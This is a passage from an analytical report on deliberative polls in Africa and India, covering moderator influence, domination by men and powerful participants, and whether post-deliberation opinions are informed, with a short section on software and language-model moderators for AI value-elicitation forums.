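| Butaleja | 217 | 15 | 171 | 92 |
| Tamale | 208 | 15 | 165 | 91 |
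| Nsanje | 468 | 24 | 342 | 164 |
| Tanzania | 370 | 25 | 290 | 155 |

Groups of 20 lose more than groups of 14, which is a reason to prefer many small groups. The figures for Nsanje are also too high, because they ignore how similar neighbours already were before they arrived. The figures for Tanzania are approximate, because the organisers reshuffled the groups.

A moderate correlation within groups would change some of the researchers' conclusions. Chirawurah and colleagues mark 27 of the 40 changes of opinion in Tamale as statistically significant in their main table, though they count 28 in the text. Their significance tests appear to treat participants as independent. If the changes were correlated within groups at 0.1, the standard errors would be about 1.5 times as large, and about seven of the 27 changes would no longer be significant at the 5 percent level. One of the seven is the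 increased support for a ban on growing vegetables with untreated waste water, one of the few proposals in the poll that would clearly make someone worse off. The largest change, on training for backyard gardens, would remain clearly significant.

The Tanzanian poll suggests which column of the table is more realistic. Sandefur and colleagues found that the differences between groups after deliberation were not jointly significant, so they could easily have arisen by chance. By a rough calculation, a test on 25 groups of that size would detect a correlation of 0.1 about 95 percent of the time, but a correlation of 0.02 only about a quarter of the time. The Tanzanian groups therefore probably had a correlation well below 0.1, at least weeks after deliberation. If Tamale's groups were similar, most of its significant results would stand. The Tamale researchers could check this with data they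 already have.

A high correlation would still not prove that moderators were responsible. If one group in Tamale had ended up unusually keen on drip irrigation, the reason might be that its moderator kept returning to the subject, or that one member was a gardener who described how well it worked. The moderator and the members always appeared together, so no analysis of the survey answers could separate their effects.

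In São Tomé and Príncipe, leaders ran several meetings with different people, so researchers could see whether a leader's meetings showed the same pattern in different places. Tanzanian moderators led only one session on each topic, so Sandefur and colleagues could not repeat that analysis and had to rely on the moderators' stated opinions. A test based on those opinions would miss a moderator who swayed people in a direction unrelated to her survey answers, for example by giving more time to whoever spoke most fluently.

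Organisers could get better evidence with little extra work by having moderators swap groups halfway through each topic. The organisers could then compare pairs of groups that had shared a moderator with pairs that had not. If the pairs that shared a moderator were consistently more alike, the moderators would be the likely reason. With only 15 groups, a single poll would detect only a strong effect, but organisers could combine the results of several polls with the same design. They could also ask a few people who did not know the moderators' opinions to read the transcripts and mark every comment that seemed to favour one side.

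None of these comparisons would reveal a bias that all the moderators shared. If every graduate student in Tamale thought environmentally friendly toilets were a good idea, every group would have felt the same slight pressure, so it would not have caused differences between groups. Recruiting moderators with a range of opinions and backgrounds, rather than from one university department, would reduce this risk and make any influence easier to detect.

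### Software as a moderator

Forums on AI often use software instead of human moderators. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of online deliberation, gives moderators' bias as one reason to automate the role. It distinguishes tools that assist a human moderator from programs that replace one. The platform that Fishkin and others at Stanford built replaces the moderator.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the platform's design, which draws on experience with moderators in face-to-face polls. The platform assigns people to video rooms, ideally with 8 to 15 in each. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue, and the software gives each person the floor in turn. It also prompts quiet participants to contribute, moves the group through the agenda and helps it produce its questions or other results. Organisers can monitor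 the rooms live. The designers wanted the group to run its own conversation instead of depending on a moderator's personality.

A human moderator may have opinions about AI glasses and look pleased when someone gives the answer they hoped for. Using a queue and a timer instead removes this most obvious source of steering and gives every room the same treatment. It would also be very cheap to run in hundreds of groups at once, which matters to a company that wants samples from many countries.

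The software is neutral largely because it does less than a human moderator. It manages turns, but it cannot notice that someone has misunderstood a proposal and explain it again in simpler words, as a human moderator in Tamale could. In a group where some members cannot read, the confusion may persist, or the best-educated member may start explaining and become an unofficial moderator with no training and no duty to be neutral.

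Turn-taking rules can also favour some people. A queue suits those who are quick to press a button and comfortable on a video call. A nudge to speak might give a shy participant the opening she needs, or embarrass her in front of strangers. Organisers can measure speaking time to see whether nudges make participation more equal, but that would not show whether the others took her seriously.

Language is a smaller problem for turn-taking than for anything else the software might do. A timer works as well in Lumasaba or Chichewa as in English, provided that someone has translated the buttons and recorded the prompts for people who cannot read them. Language is a bigger problem when the software has to interpret the discussion, for instance to detect abuse or judge whether the group has covered both sides. Speech recognition is usually less accurate in languages with little recorded training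 data, and their speakers often switch languages mid-sentence. A program that made more errors transcribing one side than the other could report that a group had neglected an argument that someone had in fact made.

Participants' preferences are a weak basis for comparing human and automated moderation. People may rate a charming moderator highly without noticing that she steered them, or dislike a strict automated queue that treated everyone fairly. A better test would randomly assign groups to trained moderators or software, then compare what participants learned, how equally they spoke, how much their opinions changed and how similar each group's members became. In low-income countries, the test would need to include people who cannot read, since they lose the most when nobody is there to explain.

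Unlike a queue, a moderator based on a language model could offer explanations. *Reason Against the Machine* describes early steps in this direction, including a program that works out the structure of a discussion and posts messages to move it along. Another program learned from how human moderators had solved problems in earlier online discussions, and might have picked up their biases along with their skills. Current models can do much more, including summarising what people have said, answering questions and raising objections in ordinary speech. Each of these abilities could also influence participants' opinions. For example, a summary that mentions one side's best argument and the other side's worst would influence opinion more than a moderator's nod.

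There still seems to be little good evidence on how much an AI moderator sways a deliberating group. The São Tomé experiment is a reason for caution because it suggests that a discussion leader who is free to argue can have a large effect on the outcome. The Tanzanian experiment is more encouraging, but its moderators said little, which makes them more like a simple speaking queue than a talkative AI moderator.

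An AI moderator would also make shared bias worse. Human moderators differ, so some of their biases cancel out and the rest show up as differences between groups. If one model moderated every group, it could push them all in the same direction by similar amounts. The correlation within groups could then be close to zero, which would look reassuring, even though the whole sample had shifted.

This would be especially awkward in value elicitation. A developer that used its own model to moderate a forum on how that model should behave would be letting the model's existing values shape the advice about changing them. The company might not intend this or notice it. It could check by randomly assigning some rooms to models from different developers and others to a queue with no language model. If opinions on the same proposals differed by moderator, the company would know that the moderator had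 affected them, and roughly by how much.

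## Whether men, the educated and the powerful dominate discussion

Even if the moderator stays neutral, other group members may not. A woman who has never been to school may be grouped with a teacher, a large landowner or a relative of the chief, and she will still live near them after the event. Sanders and Young feared that educated and powerful participants would impose their views on the others. Researchers who tested for this in the African polls found little sign of it, but their method has a serious weakness, and recordings of who spoke give more cause for concern.

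### How researchers measure domination

Ahuja, in *Examining Distortions in Malawi’s First Deliberative Poll*, a master's project at Stanford, sets out the usual calculation:

domination = (group's average after − group's average before) × R

R is +1 if the advantaged members began above the group's average and −1 if they began below it. Suppose a group rates a dyke at 6 before the discussions and 6.4 afterwards. If its men began at 7, the group has moved 0.4 points towards them, and the score is +0.4. If they began at 5, it has moved away from them, and the score is −0.4.

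Researchers repeat this for every group and every question, then count how often the score is positive. The reasoning is that groups should move towards the views of the advantaged most of the time if the advantaged are imposing them, and about half the time if the advantaged have no special influence. The table gives the results, where a case is one group's rating of one question.

| Poll | Cases | Towards men | Towards the more educated | Towards the older |
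|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bududa | 504 | 21% | 24% | 47% |
| Butaleja | 540 | 25% | 42% | 53% |
| Tamale | 285 | 43% | 54% | 51% (over-fifties) |
| Nsanje | 1,512 | 49% | 40% | Not tested |

Fishkin and colleagues conclude that the advantaged did not impose their views in Uganda and that all parts of the sample seemed to be learning from each other. Chirawurah and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about Tamale, where they combined the 40 proposals into 19 indices before counting.

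In Tamale, nearly all the published shares for education are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that only 12 of the 15 groups had enough better-educated members for a comparison. The Nsanje count includes questions about personal values and trust in the government, but the shares are almost the same for the 32 policy options alone.

In Nsanje, Ahuja also looked at people who owned more land and at better-educated men who owned more land. The average score was close to zero for both. Neither of the two communities dominated the other, and men had no more apparent influence on family planning than on flood warnings. On whether a widow should keep the family's land, nine of the 24 groups moved towards the men's starting view.

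### Why a low score is hard to interpret

Suppose a group has equal numbers of men and women. The women rate a new clinic at 8 and the men rate it at 6, so the average is 7. After watching the briefing video, everyone raises their rating by half a point. The women are now at 8.5, the men at 6.5 and the average at 7.5. Because the men began below the average and the average rose, the change counts in the calculation as a move away from the men.

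It would record the same movement if the men had talked for two days while the women sat in silence. The result depends entirely on who started higher and which way the ratings went. More generally, if a rise is equally likely whoever started higher, the expected share is:

share towards men = (r × m) + (1 − r) × (1 − m)

Here r is the share of cases in which the rating rose, and m is the share in which the men started higher. In Tamale, 39 of the 40 average ratings rose. If ratings rose in 90 percent of cases and men started higher in 40 percent, the expected share would be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42 percent, almost exactly what Chirawurah and colleagues found. This calculation does not include any influence by the men. The Tamale figure may therefore show little more than that men were somewhat less enthusiastic than women before anyone met.

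The results from Bududa are harder to explain. Fishkin and colleagues list 15 options on which opinion changed at least marginally significantly, and ratings rose on all 15. A general rise could have lowered the share if women were more favourable at the start, but probably not as far as 21 percent. The polarisation results imply that only a little over half of the cases in Bududa were rises (r = 0.54), assuming that nearly all of them began above the midpoint. With that r, the formula cannot give a share below 46 percent, whatever m is.

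So groups in Bududa must have tended to rise where women had started higher than men and fall where women had started lower. The women may have been more persuasive, or they may have begun closer to the view that the evidence supported, for instance because they usually fetched the water or took sick children to the clinic. The way the researchers handled missing answers could also have contributed. If everyone had equal influence, groups should not move away from the men four times out of five, so a share of 21 percent needs explaining as much as one of 79 percent would, although Fishkin and colleagues treat the low shares as good news.

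The hundreds of cases also make these results look more precise than they are. All 14 groups in Bududa watched the same video and heard the same experts, so their ratings of an option tended to shift in the same direction. In the extreme case, each option would count as only one independent case, like a single coin toss. With 36 options, chance alone would then put the share between about 34 and 66 percent in 19 polls out of 20. Both Ugandan results for men fall outside that range, as does the result for education in Bududa. By the same reasoning, every result from Tamale and Nsanje is consistent with chance.

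Domination can also happen without moving the average. Opinion in Nsanje changed very little, and if nobody changes an answer, the score is zero. That is true whether people weighed every argument and found their first opinion sound, or a few confident men dismissed each objection until the others stopped raising them.

The calculation also leaves out arguments that nobody made. A widow might know that a resettlement plan would put her land in her brother-in-law's name, and decide not to mention it while he was in the room. Her confidential rating would reflect what she knew, but the other members would rate the plan without knowing it. The scores do not show who influenced the agenda either, because researchers can calculate them only for proposals already on the list.

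### Whether groups became more extreme or more alike

The polarisation calculation has the same form, with a plus sign for movement away from the midpoint and a minus sign for movement towards it. Groups polarised in 54 percent of cases in Bududa, 51 percent in Butaleja and 52 percent in Nsanje.

Those figures are much lower than those in an American study by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, which Fishkin and colleagues use for comparison. In that study, groups in liberal Boulder moved further left in 80 percent of cases, and groups in conservative Colorado Springs moved further right in 93 percent. The American groups consisted of people who already leaned the same way, while the African groups were randomly mixed and received a balanced briefing.

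About half of the groups polarised on average, but the share varied widely between questions. In Nsanje, 22 of the 24 groups polarised on how much economic value the river provides, and 19 did on by-laws against child marriage. On the nine options about relocation, the most divisive subject, the share averaged only 41 percent in Ahuja's figures, so groups were more likely to move towards the middle than to become more extreme.

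The sample in Tamale polarised in this sense on nearly everything, because ratings that were already high rose further. That is not necessarily a fault. People who already favour a campaign against cholera should probably favour it more after hearing good reasons for it. Researchers would need to know what people said to each other to tell persuasion from social pressure.

Ahuja's strongest evidence against pressure to conform is the spread of answers within each group, which should have narrowed if the less confident had deferred to the more confident. Ahuja subtracted the standard deviation of each group's answers after the discussions from the standard deviation before. Averaged over all the questions, answers became more varied in all 24 groups, though the changes were tiny. Careless answers can also keep opinions spread out, but one would not expect this result if most members had adopted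 a powerful person's view.

Some participants in Nsanje argued forcefully. One who opposed relocation said, "I would strangle the neck of the person that started this idea". An upland resident objected that people from the lowland brought diseases with them. Ahuja used software to classify the participants' statements as positive, negative or neutral and found almost no relationship between the tone of a group's discussion and how much the group polarised.

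### Who spoke in Nsanje

Researchers recorded and transcribed all 24 discussions in Nsanje, and noted each speaker's sex in some of the transcripts. Ahuja gives the number of these as nine in one place and as a third of the 24, or eight, in another. Ahuja compared women's share of the words with their share of the group, leaving out the moderator and anything participants said in unison. If women made up 40 percent of a group, they should have contributed about 40 percent of the words.

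In Nsanje, women spoke less than their share in every group but one, and their turns were shorter than men's, even though moderators had encouraged them to speak. Men already outnumbered women in nearly every group, so this made the imbalance worse.

One exchange shows that it matters how others respond to a speaker, as well as who speaks. A woman in the seventeenth group had grown frustrated with lowland residents who distrusted the government, and pleaded with them to believe that it wanted the best for them. The moderator and others laughed. A shy participant who heard the moderator laugh might well have kept her own opinion to herself, even if the laughter was friendly or the woman's argument was weak.

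The groups in which women spoke least were not the ones that moved most towards the men's views. Ahuja thinks this is because so little domination was measured in any group. The small number of groups is an equally good explanation, because with only eight or nine, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The comparison could therefore have detected only a very strong relationship.

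The confidential survey offers some protection because a woman who said nothing for two days still gave her own ratings, and they counted as much as those of the man who talked the most. In a public meeting, her silence would usually be taken as consent. But the survey gives equal weight only to people's conclusions. If women were a third of the participants but made a fifth of the arguments, everyone, including the women, formed their opinions after hearing arguments that came disproportionately from men.

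### Who attended, spoke and prevailed in Kampala

Speaking less would matter little if everyone were equally likely to get the outcome they wanted. The best test of whether they are comes from Kampala, Uganda, where the city authority was planning a Citizens' Charter to set standards for public services. In *Three Facets of Political Inequality*, Bosancianu, Garcia-Hernandez and Humphreys (2020) followed residents from an initial survey to the decisions of 188 small meetings. Humphreys had also led the study of discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe.

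Interviewers surveyed 2,312 people, usually four men and four women in each randomly chosen neighbourhood. About a tenth of the sample came from occupational groups such as motorcycle taxi drivers and market sellers, who use the city's services but may live outside it. The researchers then randomly chose two-thirds of the neighbourhoods for meetings. City officials led a randomly chosen half of the meetings, and trained staff from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action led the rest.

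The meetings lasted between an hour and an hour and a half, with six to eight people in each. They covered five main topics, on which the researchers expected residents to disagree:

- how detailed the city's published budgets should be
- whether officials should communicate through village meetings, drop-in centres or social media
- whether spending should favour growth or the neediest
- whether to raise fees and taxes in return for better services
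- whether an outside body should monitor the charter

Two observers used handheld devices to time every contribution. At the end of each topic, the moderator recorded the group's decision.

Only 913 of the 1,656 people invited (55 percent) came, compared with 85 percent or more in the polls in rural Uganda, Tamale and Nsanje. When someone was missing, staff looked for a willing passer-by of the same sex. The participants were therefore not a purely random sample, although the analysis of speech covers only those the researchers had surveyed beforehand.

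Despite the low turnout, attendance was fairly equal. Men were no more likely to come than women, and better-educated people were no more likely to come than less-educated people. Poorer people were slightly more likely to come than richer ones. The researchers had paid for transport, offered refreshments and telephoned people to remind them. Politically active people were still clearly overrepresented. The table compares attendance with what happened afterwards.

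| Group | Attendance | Speaking time | Agreement between their views and the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Same as women | 116 seconds more | No consistent advantage |
| The better educated | Same as others | More | Depended on the topic |
| The wealthier | Slightly lower | No clear difference | Depended on the topic |
| Native speakers of Luganda | Same as others | 49 seconds more | No consistent advantage |

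The average participant spoke for only five to seven minutes, so an extra two minutes is a large advantage. Men also made more contributions without waiting for the moderator to call on them. Luganda is the main local language, and people who had learned it later in life spoke up less often. Any forum that makes people deliberate in a second language may have the same problem.

To find out who prevailed, Bosancianu and colleagues checked whether each person's preference in the initial survey matched the group's decision. Wealthier people were more likely to get what they wanted on fees and monitoring, but less likely on budgets and communication. Across all five topics, no group consistently got its way. The researchers conclude that unequal speech does not necessarily lead to unequal results.

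This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of whether men dominated, because men's and women's preferences differed clearly on only two of the five topics, spending priorities and outside monitoring. On the other three, women would have been about as likely to get what they wanted even if men had made every decision. The results for wealth are more informative because richer and poorer residents disagreed about all five topics.

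People who attended were also no more likely to get the decision they wanted than people who stayed at home. One could read this as a success, since the 743 absentees did not lose out by staying away, but there is also no sign that attending and speaking gave anyone more influence over the decision.

Moderators had more effect than any group of residents. In a 2023 presentation of the study, Bosancianu, Humphreys and Garcia-Hernandez report that the moderator's identity explained 10 to 25 percent of the variation in decisions. They suggest moderators may have stopped men from dominating, either by imposing their own views or by giving more weight to quieter people. If they did impose their views, the decisions were fair between men and women only because neither group had much control over them.

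Neither the moderators' preferences nor the participants' seemed to explain how a particular meeting decided, which puzzled the researchers and supports this less comfortable reading. Deciding by lottery would also treat men and women equally. *Representative outcomes through citizen consultative meetings* (Humphreys, Bosancianu and colleagues, 2020), the project's policy brief, is more positive. It recommends such meetings as an effective way to learn what citizens want, because the decisions resembled the survey results on average. Both findings can be true, since the decisions of 188 meetings together may resemble public opinion even if a single meeting is a poor guide to what its own members wanted.

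Officials led some of the meetings and independent moderators led the others. The officials could have dominated their meetings in a way that residents could not. Each group discussed whether the city authority was going in the right direction, and eight of the 15 officials recorded agreement at every meeting they led. Only one of the ten independent moderators did, and that moderator led a single meeting. Residents may have been reluctant to criticise the authority in front of its employee, or officials may have recorded mixed views as agreement. The overall rate of agreement differed by about 16 percentage points between the two kinds of meeting, which is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

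There is less evidence that officials favoured some residents over others. The summary of the 2020 paper mentions signs that they responded more to men and to Luganda speakers, but the main results do not support this. With all five topics combined, men's advantage in meetings led by officials differed from their advantage in other meetings by less than one percentage point. The 2023 presentation also reports no sign that any group did better under officials.

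The Kampala meetings lacked some safeguards of the deliberative polls in Uganda, Tamale and Nsanje, such as two days of discussion and a confidential final survey. But the Kampala researchers measured attendance, speech and outcomes for the same people, which none of those polls did. Their results show why a speaking gap like the one in Nsanje does not by itself prove that men got their way.

### Who gets an answer in India's village assemblies

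A person can speak at length and still have no effect if nobody takes up the point. Studies of gram sabhas, India's village assemblies, have tried to measure whether people were heard as well as whether they spoke. The assemblies are open meetings with no random sample. They help decide who receives benefits, so participants have more at stake than in most deliberative polls and more reason to defer to, or challenge, the people in charge.

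Parthasarathy, Palaniswamy and Rao (2019), in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, used language-processing software to analyse transcripts of assemblies in southern India. They found that women were less likely than men to speak, to set the agenda, and to get a relevant reply from state officials when they did speak. A count of speaking time would have shown only part of this disadvantage.

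The assemblies did, however, give citizens real opportunities to challenge their elected officials, according to *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*. This is further evidence against Hardin's claim that deliberation suits only intellectuals. It also suggests that rural women were held back less by a lack of things to say than by how they were treated at the meetings.

India reserves at least a third of village council seats, and a third of council presidencies, for women. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that these quotas made women in the audience more likely to be heard, but did little to make them more likely to speak. One possible reason is that a woman presiding over the meeting can insist that an official answer a question he would otherwise have ignored.

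*Unheard Voices* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy) reports that a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu increased women's attendance, their likelihood of speaking and their speaking time. There was no evidence that it gave women more influence over the agenda or more relevant replies from officials. Organisers who give every participant equal time may therefore increase women's participation without increasing their influence.

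Landowners seem to have had an advantage too. In *Is Deliberation Equitable?*, Ban and Rao (2008) matched 131 transcripts with household surveys and found that the meetings favoured the public works preferences of households with more land. *Who has voice in a deliberative democracy?* (Ban, Jha and Rao, 2012) is a related study of 127 assemblies held in 2003.

Landowners' advantage probably comes partly from caste, the hereditary status that still shapes whom many villagers marry, work for and eat with. Dalits, whom higher castes once treated as untouchable, own much less land on average than other rural Indians. A test of domination that compared only men with women, and graduates with everyone else, could miss the effect of caste completely. A poor, less educated man from a locally powerful caste might have more influence than an educated Dalit woman, but the usual calculation would count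 him only as advantaged by sex and disadvantaged by schooling.

Caste could also matter in a deliberative poll with random groups, because members of a small caste will often be alone among people of higher status. A surname often reveals a person's caste, and neighbours know it anyway. Organisers of any forum in India, including one on AI, would need to ask about caste in the baseline survey to tell whether it affected the discussion. They could also give moderators only participants' first names.

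The main lesson for deliberative polls is to record who gets a response. In Uganda, Tamale and Nsanje, each small group agreed on questions for the experts from those its members suggested. The transcripts could show how often a group adopted a woman's question, and whether the experts answered it as fully as a man's. If women made 30 percent of the suggestions but groups sent only 10 percent of these to the panel, that would suggest a problem that the ratings and speaking times would not reveal.

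### A better test of influence

Random assignment to groups allows a better measure of domination. By chance, some women will be grouped with men who strongly support a proposal, and others with men who oppose it. If men influence women, the women grouped with supporters should end up more favourable to the proposal than those grouped with opponents.

Suppose the women in two groups begin at 8, while the men begin at 8 in one group and at 4 in the other. The briefing adds half a point to everyone's rating. If the men have no influence, the women in both groups end at 8.5. If the women in the second group end at 7.5 instead, a 4-point gap between the two sets of men has produced a 1-point gap between the women, so the men's influence is 0.25. The half-point rise doesn't change this figure because it affects both groups equally.

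Researchers can then reverse the calculation to see how far men followed women. If both figures were 0.25, men and women would be influencing each other equally, as they should in good deliberation. If men's influence on women were 0.25 and women's influence on men were 0.05, that would be good evidence of domination, even if groups had moved towards the men only 21 percent of the time. With about 15 groups, a single proposal would give a very rough estimate, but researchers could combine dozens of proposals and several polls. The teams in Uganda, Tamale and Nsanje already have the data for this.

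To find out what women hold back in front of men, organisers would have to vary who is in the groups, for example by randomly assigning some women to women-only groups with a female moderator and the rest to mixed groups. If the women-only groups raised arguments that never came up in the mixed ones, or reached different considered opinions, the men's presence would be the likely reason. Men in the mixed groups would hear from fewer women, but organisers could reduce this drawback by bringing everyone together halfway through and having each women-only group present its arguments to the others.

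## Whether opinions after deliberation are informed local preferences

Even if no moderator steered a group and no member dominated it, a participant's second answer may not be an informed preference. A farmer in Butaleja might rate a ban on settling in flood-prone areas at 4 before the event and 8 afterwards. She may have learned from the briefing that floods now reach land she had thought was safe. She may have known that already but been convinced by a neighbour's argument for the ban. She may have sensed that the organisers, who were paying her, wanted a higher rating. Or she may never have had a settled opinion and picked a different number the second time.

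The 8 would be a considered opinion only if it came from learning and argument. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish the four causes.

| Cause of the change | Evidence one would expect |
|---|---|
| Learning | People who only receive the information change too, and those who learn most change most |
| Argument | People who also discuss the information change more than people who only receive it |
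| A wish to please | Ratings rise on everything, or move towards the sponsor's position, and fall back when a stranger asks later |
| Chance | People who take both surveys without deliberating change just as much |

Most of these tests need a comparison group. The polls in Uganda, Tamale and Nsanje did not have one, so their evidence is indirect: which answers changed, in which direction, and what reasons people gave. The poll in Tanzania had comparison groups.

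### What changed in Uganda, Tamale and Nsanje

Participants in Butaleja changed their minds in both directions. The table shows the share who rated each proposal as important, meaning above 5 out of 10.

| Proposal in Butaleja | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Send flood warnings by text message | 60% | 42% |
| Give flood warnings by siren | 79% | 92% |
| Rezone high-risk areas so that nobody settles there | 46% | 67% |
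| Have communities manage the wetlands in the dry season | 70% | 82% |
| Have communities maintain water channels in the wet season | 78% | 67% |
| Have communities clear silt from riverbeds | 55% | 42% |
| Enforce the minimum marriage age of 18 | 87% | 94% |

Fishkin and colleagues think that people came to prefer sirens to text messages for warnings because they could not rely on having a mobile signal or electricity to charge their phones. They did not test this explanation, and it is probably incomplete, since many sirens need power too. Another likely reason is that a text message is useless to someone who can't read it, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most a primary education. In either case, residents were using knowledge that an engineer in the capital might lack. They also seem unlikely to have chosen one warning system over another to please anyone.

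The results on clearing riverbeds are also evidence against a general wish to please, which would have pushed opinion the same way in both districts. Support for making communities do this work fell in Butaleja, where the discussions brought out how much machinery it would take, but rose from 52 to 64 percent in Bududa. The results may have differed because the rivers are different or because the two panels of experts gave different advice.

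Opinions in Butaleja changed most on a forced choice between more roads and more bridges. On a scale from 0 (more roads) to 1 (more bridges), the average fell from 0.61 to 0.46. Participants wanted roads in remote areas so that they could take their produce to market. Neither answer was obviously the polite one, so this is some of the better evidence that argument changed people's minds.

The increase in support for rezoning is more ambiguous, because it brought participants closer to national policy, which already included bans on living in high-risk areas. Participants may have come to see the danger, or they may have given the answer they thought officials wanted. The researchers could compare participants who lived in those areas, and would have to move, with those who would not. If support had risen only among those who would not have to move, the overall increase would be weak evidence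 of consent to the policy.

In Tamale, ratings of the 40 proposals rose by an average of 0.44 points after deliberation, and only one fell. People who have enjoyed an event may well rate everything on its agenda more highly, so it is more informative to compare each proposal's rise with the average. Training for backyard gardens rose by 1.20 points. The ban on growing vegetables with untreated waste water rose by 0.56, which is too close to the average to distinguish from the general rise. Chirawurah and colleagues present this increase as a sign that residents were willing to make a hard choice, but it may only reflect the same enthusiasm that raised the other ratings.

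Better evidence of reasoning comes from the link between people's ratings of this ban and their answers to a separate question, whether farms should grow fewer vegetables in order to use only clean water. Those answers accounted for 9 percent of the variation in ratings of the ban before deliberation and 23 percent afterwards. Participants had apparently become more consistent, as one would expect if they now understood the trade-off. However, the two questions are nearly the same, and people might answer more consistently the second time they hear both, even without deliberating.

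In Nsanje, average ratings changed significantly for 19 of the 32 options, rising for 16 and falling for three. The most interesting changes don't show up in the overall averages, because ratings often changed differently in the upland and lowland communities.

| Option in Nsanje | Upland, before and after | Lowland, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Relocate lowland residents but let them go on farming there | 8.01, 7.71 | 2.36, 3.93 |
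| Build a dyke along the river | 6.38, 5.21 | 7.87, 9.12 |
| Build a health centre in the lowland | 5.07, 6.59 | 9.34, 9.58 |
| Let lowland residents use upland land during floods | 5.77, 7.38 | 6.51, 7.64 |

Lowland residents' ratings rose for all nine relocation options but stayed below 4, so they still rejected every one. Part of the rise may be a statistical artefact, because when most answers are at or near 0, random changes are mostly upward. The rejection is much more convincing. The government wanted these people to leave, the district council had given the poll a letter of support, and a district disaster officer sat on the expert panel, so anyone hoping to please the authorities would have supported relocation.

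Upland residents' new support for a lowland health centre also went against the government, which was withholding services from the lowlands to make people leave. One participant pointed out that cholera had killed seven people the year before and floods only two. This argument seems to have persuaded upland residents, although they may also have hoped that a clinic would stop disease from spreading to them.

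The gap between the two communities' ratings of the dyke grew from 1.5 points to 3.9, while the combined average barely changed, from 7.16 to 7.27. An upland participant had argued that water pressure could damage the dyke and cost lives. A lowland participant wanted one because the lowland already produced everything its people needed. Both communities had heard the same briefing and experts, but deliberation seems to have made each surer of its position. A company that pooled their ratings would conclude that the public mildly favours a dyke, which describes neither community well.

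### How much could be chance

If nobody's opinion had really changed, about one question in 20, or roughly two per poll, would still show a change significant at the 5 percent level. All the polls found far more changes than this, so chance cannot explain most of them, but it could explain some.

The published counts are slightly too high. Fishkin and colleagues write that all 11 changes in Butaleja were significant at the 5 percent level, but their table gives one of them a p-value of 0.091. Chirawurah and colleagues count one more change in Tamale in their text than in their table. The extra change may be the one on environmentally friendly toilets in houses, which they describe as a significant increase although its p-value is 0.052. These errors hardly affect the conclusions, but both make the polls look more successful, which is a reason for someone other than the organisers to evaluate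 them.

Researchers can correct for the number of tests by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the changes they report. With the most common correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and a limit of 5 percent, about six of the ten changes in Butaleja would remain significant, and 26 of the 27 in Tamale. Text messages and rezoning pass easily, while sirens are borderline. A significant result shows that answers changed by more than chance would explain, but not whether the cause was the deliberation, answering the same questions twice or a conversation at home.

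A different problem is that proposals rated near the top of the scale have little room to gain, since someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or go down. In Tamale, the ten proposals that started highest rose by an average of 0.26 points, and the ten that started lowest rose by 0.64. Some of the changes in ranking that Chirawurah and colleagues attribute to deliberation may therefore come from the scale's upper limit. For example, timely advice for farmers fell from 15th place to 23rd even though its rating went up.

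### A widow's land in Nsanje

Before deliberation, participants in Nsanje gave their highest rating to ensuring that a woman keeps the family land if her husband dies. Afterwards, this option ranked sixth of 32. The researchers' advice to policymakers concentrates on the top five, so a fairly small decline was enough to leave this option out.

| Participants | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
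| Everyone (468) | 9.31 | 8.87 | −0.44 |
| Men (297) | 9.26 | 8.71 | −0.55 |
| Women (171) | 9.40 | 9.15 | −0.25 |
| Lowland (246) | 9.31 | 8.61 | −0.70 |
| Upland (222) | 9.32 | 9.16 | −0.16 |

The declines among men, in the lowland and in the whole sample were statistically significant. Those among women and in the upland were not.

The high starting point made a fall more likely than a rise, but it can't fully explain the fall, because security for women in evacuation centres started almost as high, at 9.08, and ended at 9.10. A wish to please officials and charities is an even less likely cause, since they would presumably have preferred people to support widows.

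The transcripts suggest that participants thought of exceptions. One argued that a widow needs the land to feed her children and send them to school, but that a young widow who remarries should give it up. Another said that a widow should lose the land if the couple had no children. *A Deliberative Rural Community Consultation to Assess Support for Flood Risk Management* adds that men may have feared giving women more power over land, and mentions that landholding in Malawi follows the female line. That is true of much of the country, but the Sena, the majority in Nsanje, generally pass land through men. Under Sena custom, a widow's claim tends to depend on her children and on her staying with her husband's family, which closely matches the exceptions participants raised.

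So the decline has identifiable local reasons. It may also exaggerate how much opinion changed, because a scale from 0 to 10 cannot record an answer like "yes, unless she remarries". Some people who still supported the general rule may have lowered their score by a point or two to register an exception. Or a few may have turned against the rule completely. If only 5 percent of participants had gone from 10 to 1, the average would have fallen by 0.45 points, almost exactly the observed decline. Publishing the full distribution of answers would show which happened.

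Having more men than women among the participants made little direct difference to the average rating. If half had been women, and men's and women's ratings had each changed as much as they did, the average would have fallen by 0.40 points instead of 0.44. The final rating would have been 8.93 instead of 8.87, still behind the top five.

It is not clear that men changed more than women. The decline was significant among men but not among women, which does not show that the two declines differed significantly, particularly since there were far fewer women. Judging by the published p-values, the difference of 0.30 points has a standard error of about 0.24, so it could easily be chance.

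Where people lived seems to have mattered more than whether they were men or women. The lowland sample had a larger share of men, but if each sex had changed by the same amount in both places, this would have made the lowland's decline only about 0.06 points larger than the upland's, compared with the actual difference of 0.54. Nearly everyone in the lowland sample farmed, and few owned land in both areas, so lowland participants may have seen more at stake in who inherits a field. A breakdown by sex within each community would show whether lowland women shared the men's doubts.

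Men could still have influenced the result through the arguments groups heard. A typical group had about seven women and 12 or 13 men, and in the groups where researchers could measure it, women usually spoke less than their share. Only 51 of the 468 participants, about two per group, were widowed, and some of those were men. A woman whose in-laws had taken her field could have explained what happens when a village applies the exceptions, but she would have had to do so in front of a mostly male group. Ahuja's figures imply that the average rating fell in at most 15 of the 24 groups, so what people happened to hear may have made a difference. Comparing the discussions in groups where support fell with those where it rose would help investigate this.

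The decline therefore probably reflects a real local opinion about exceptions, but it is weak evidence of what the community would conclude after hearing widows properly. To find out, organisers could hold some discussions in women-only groups and ask separately about a widow with children, a childless widow and one who remarries.

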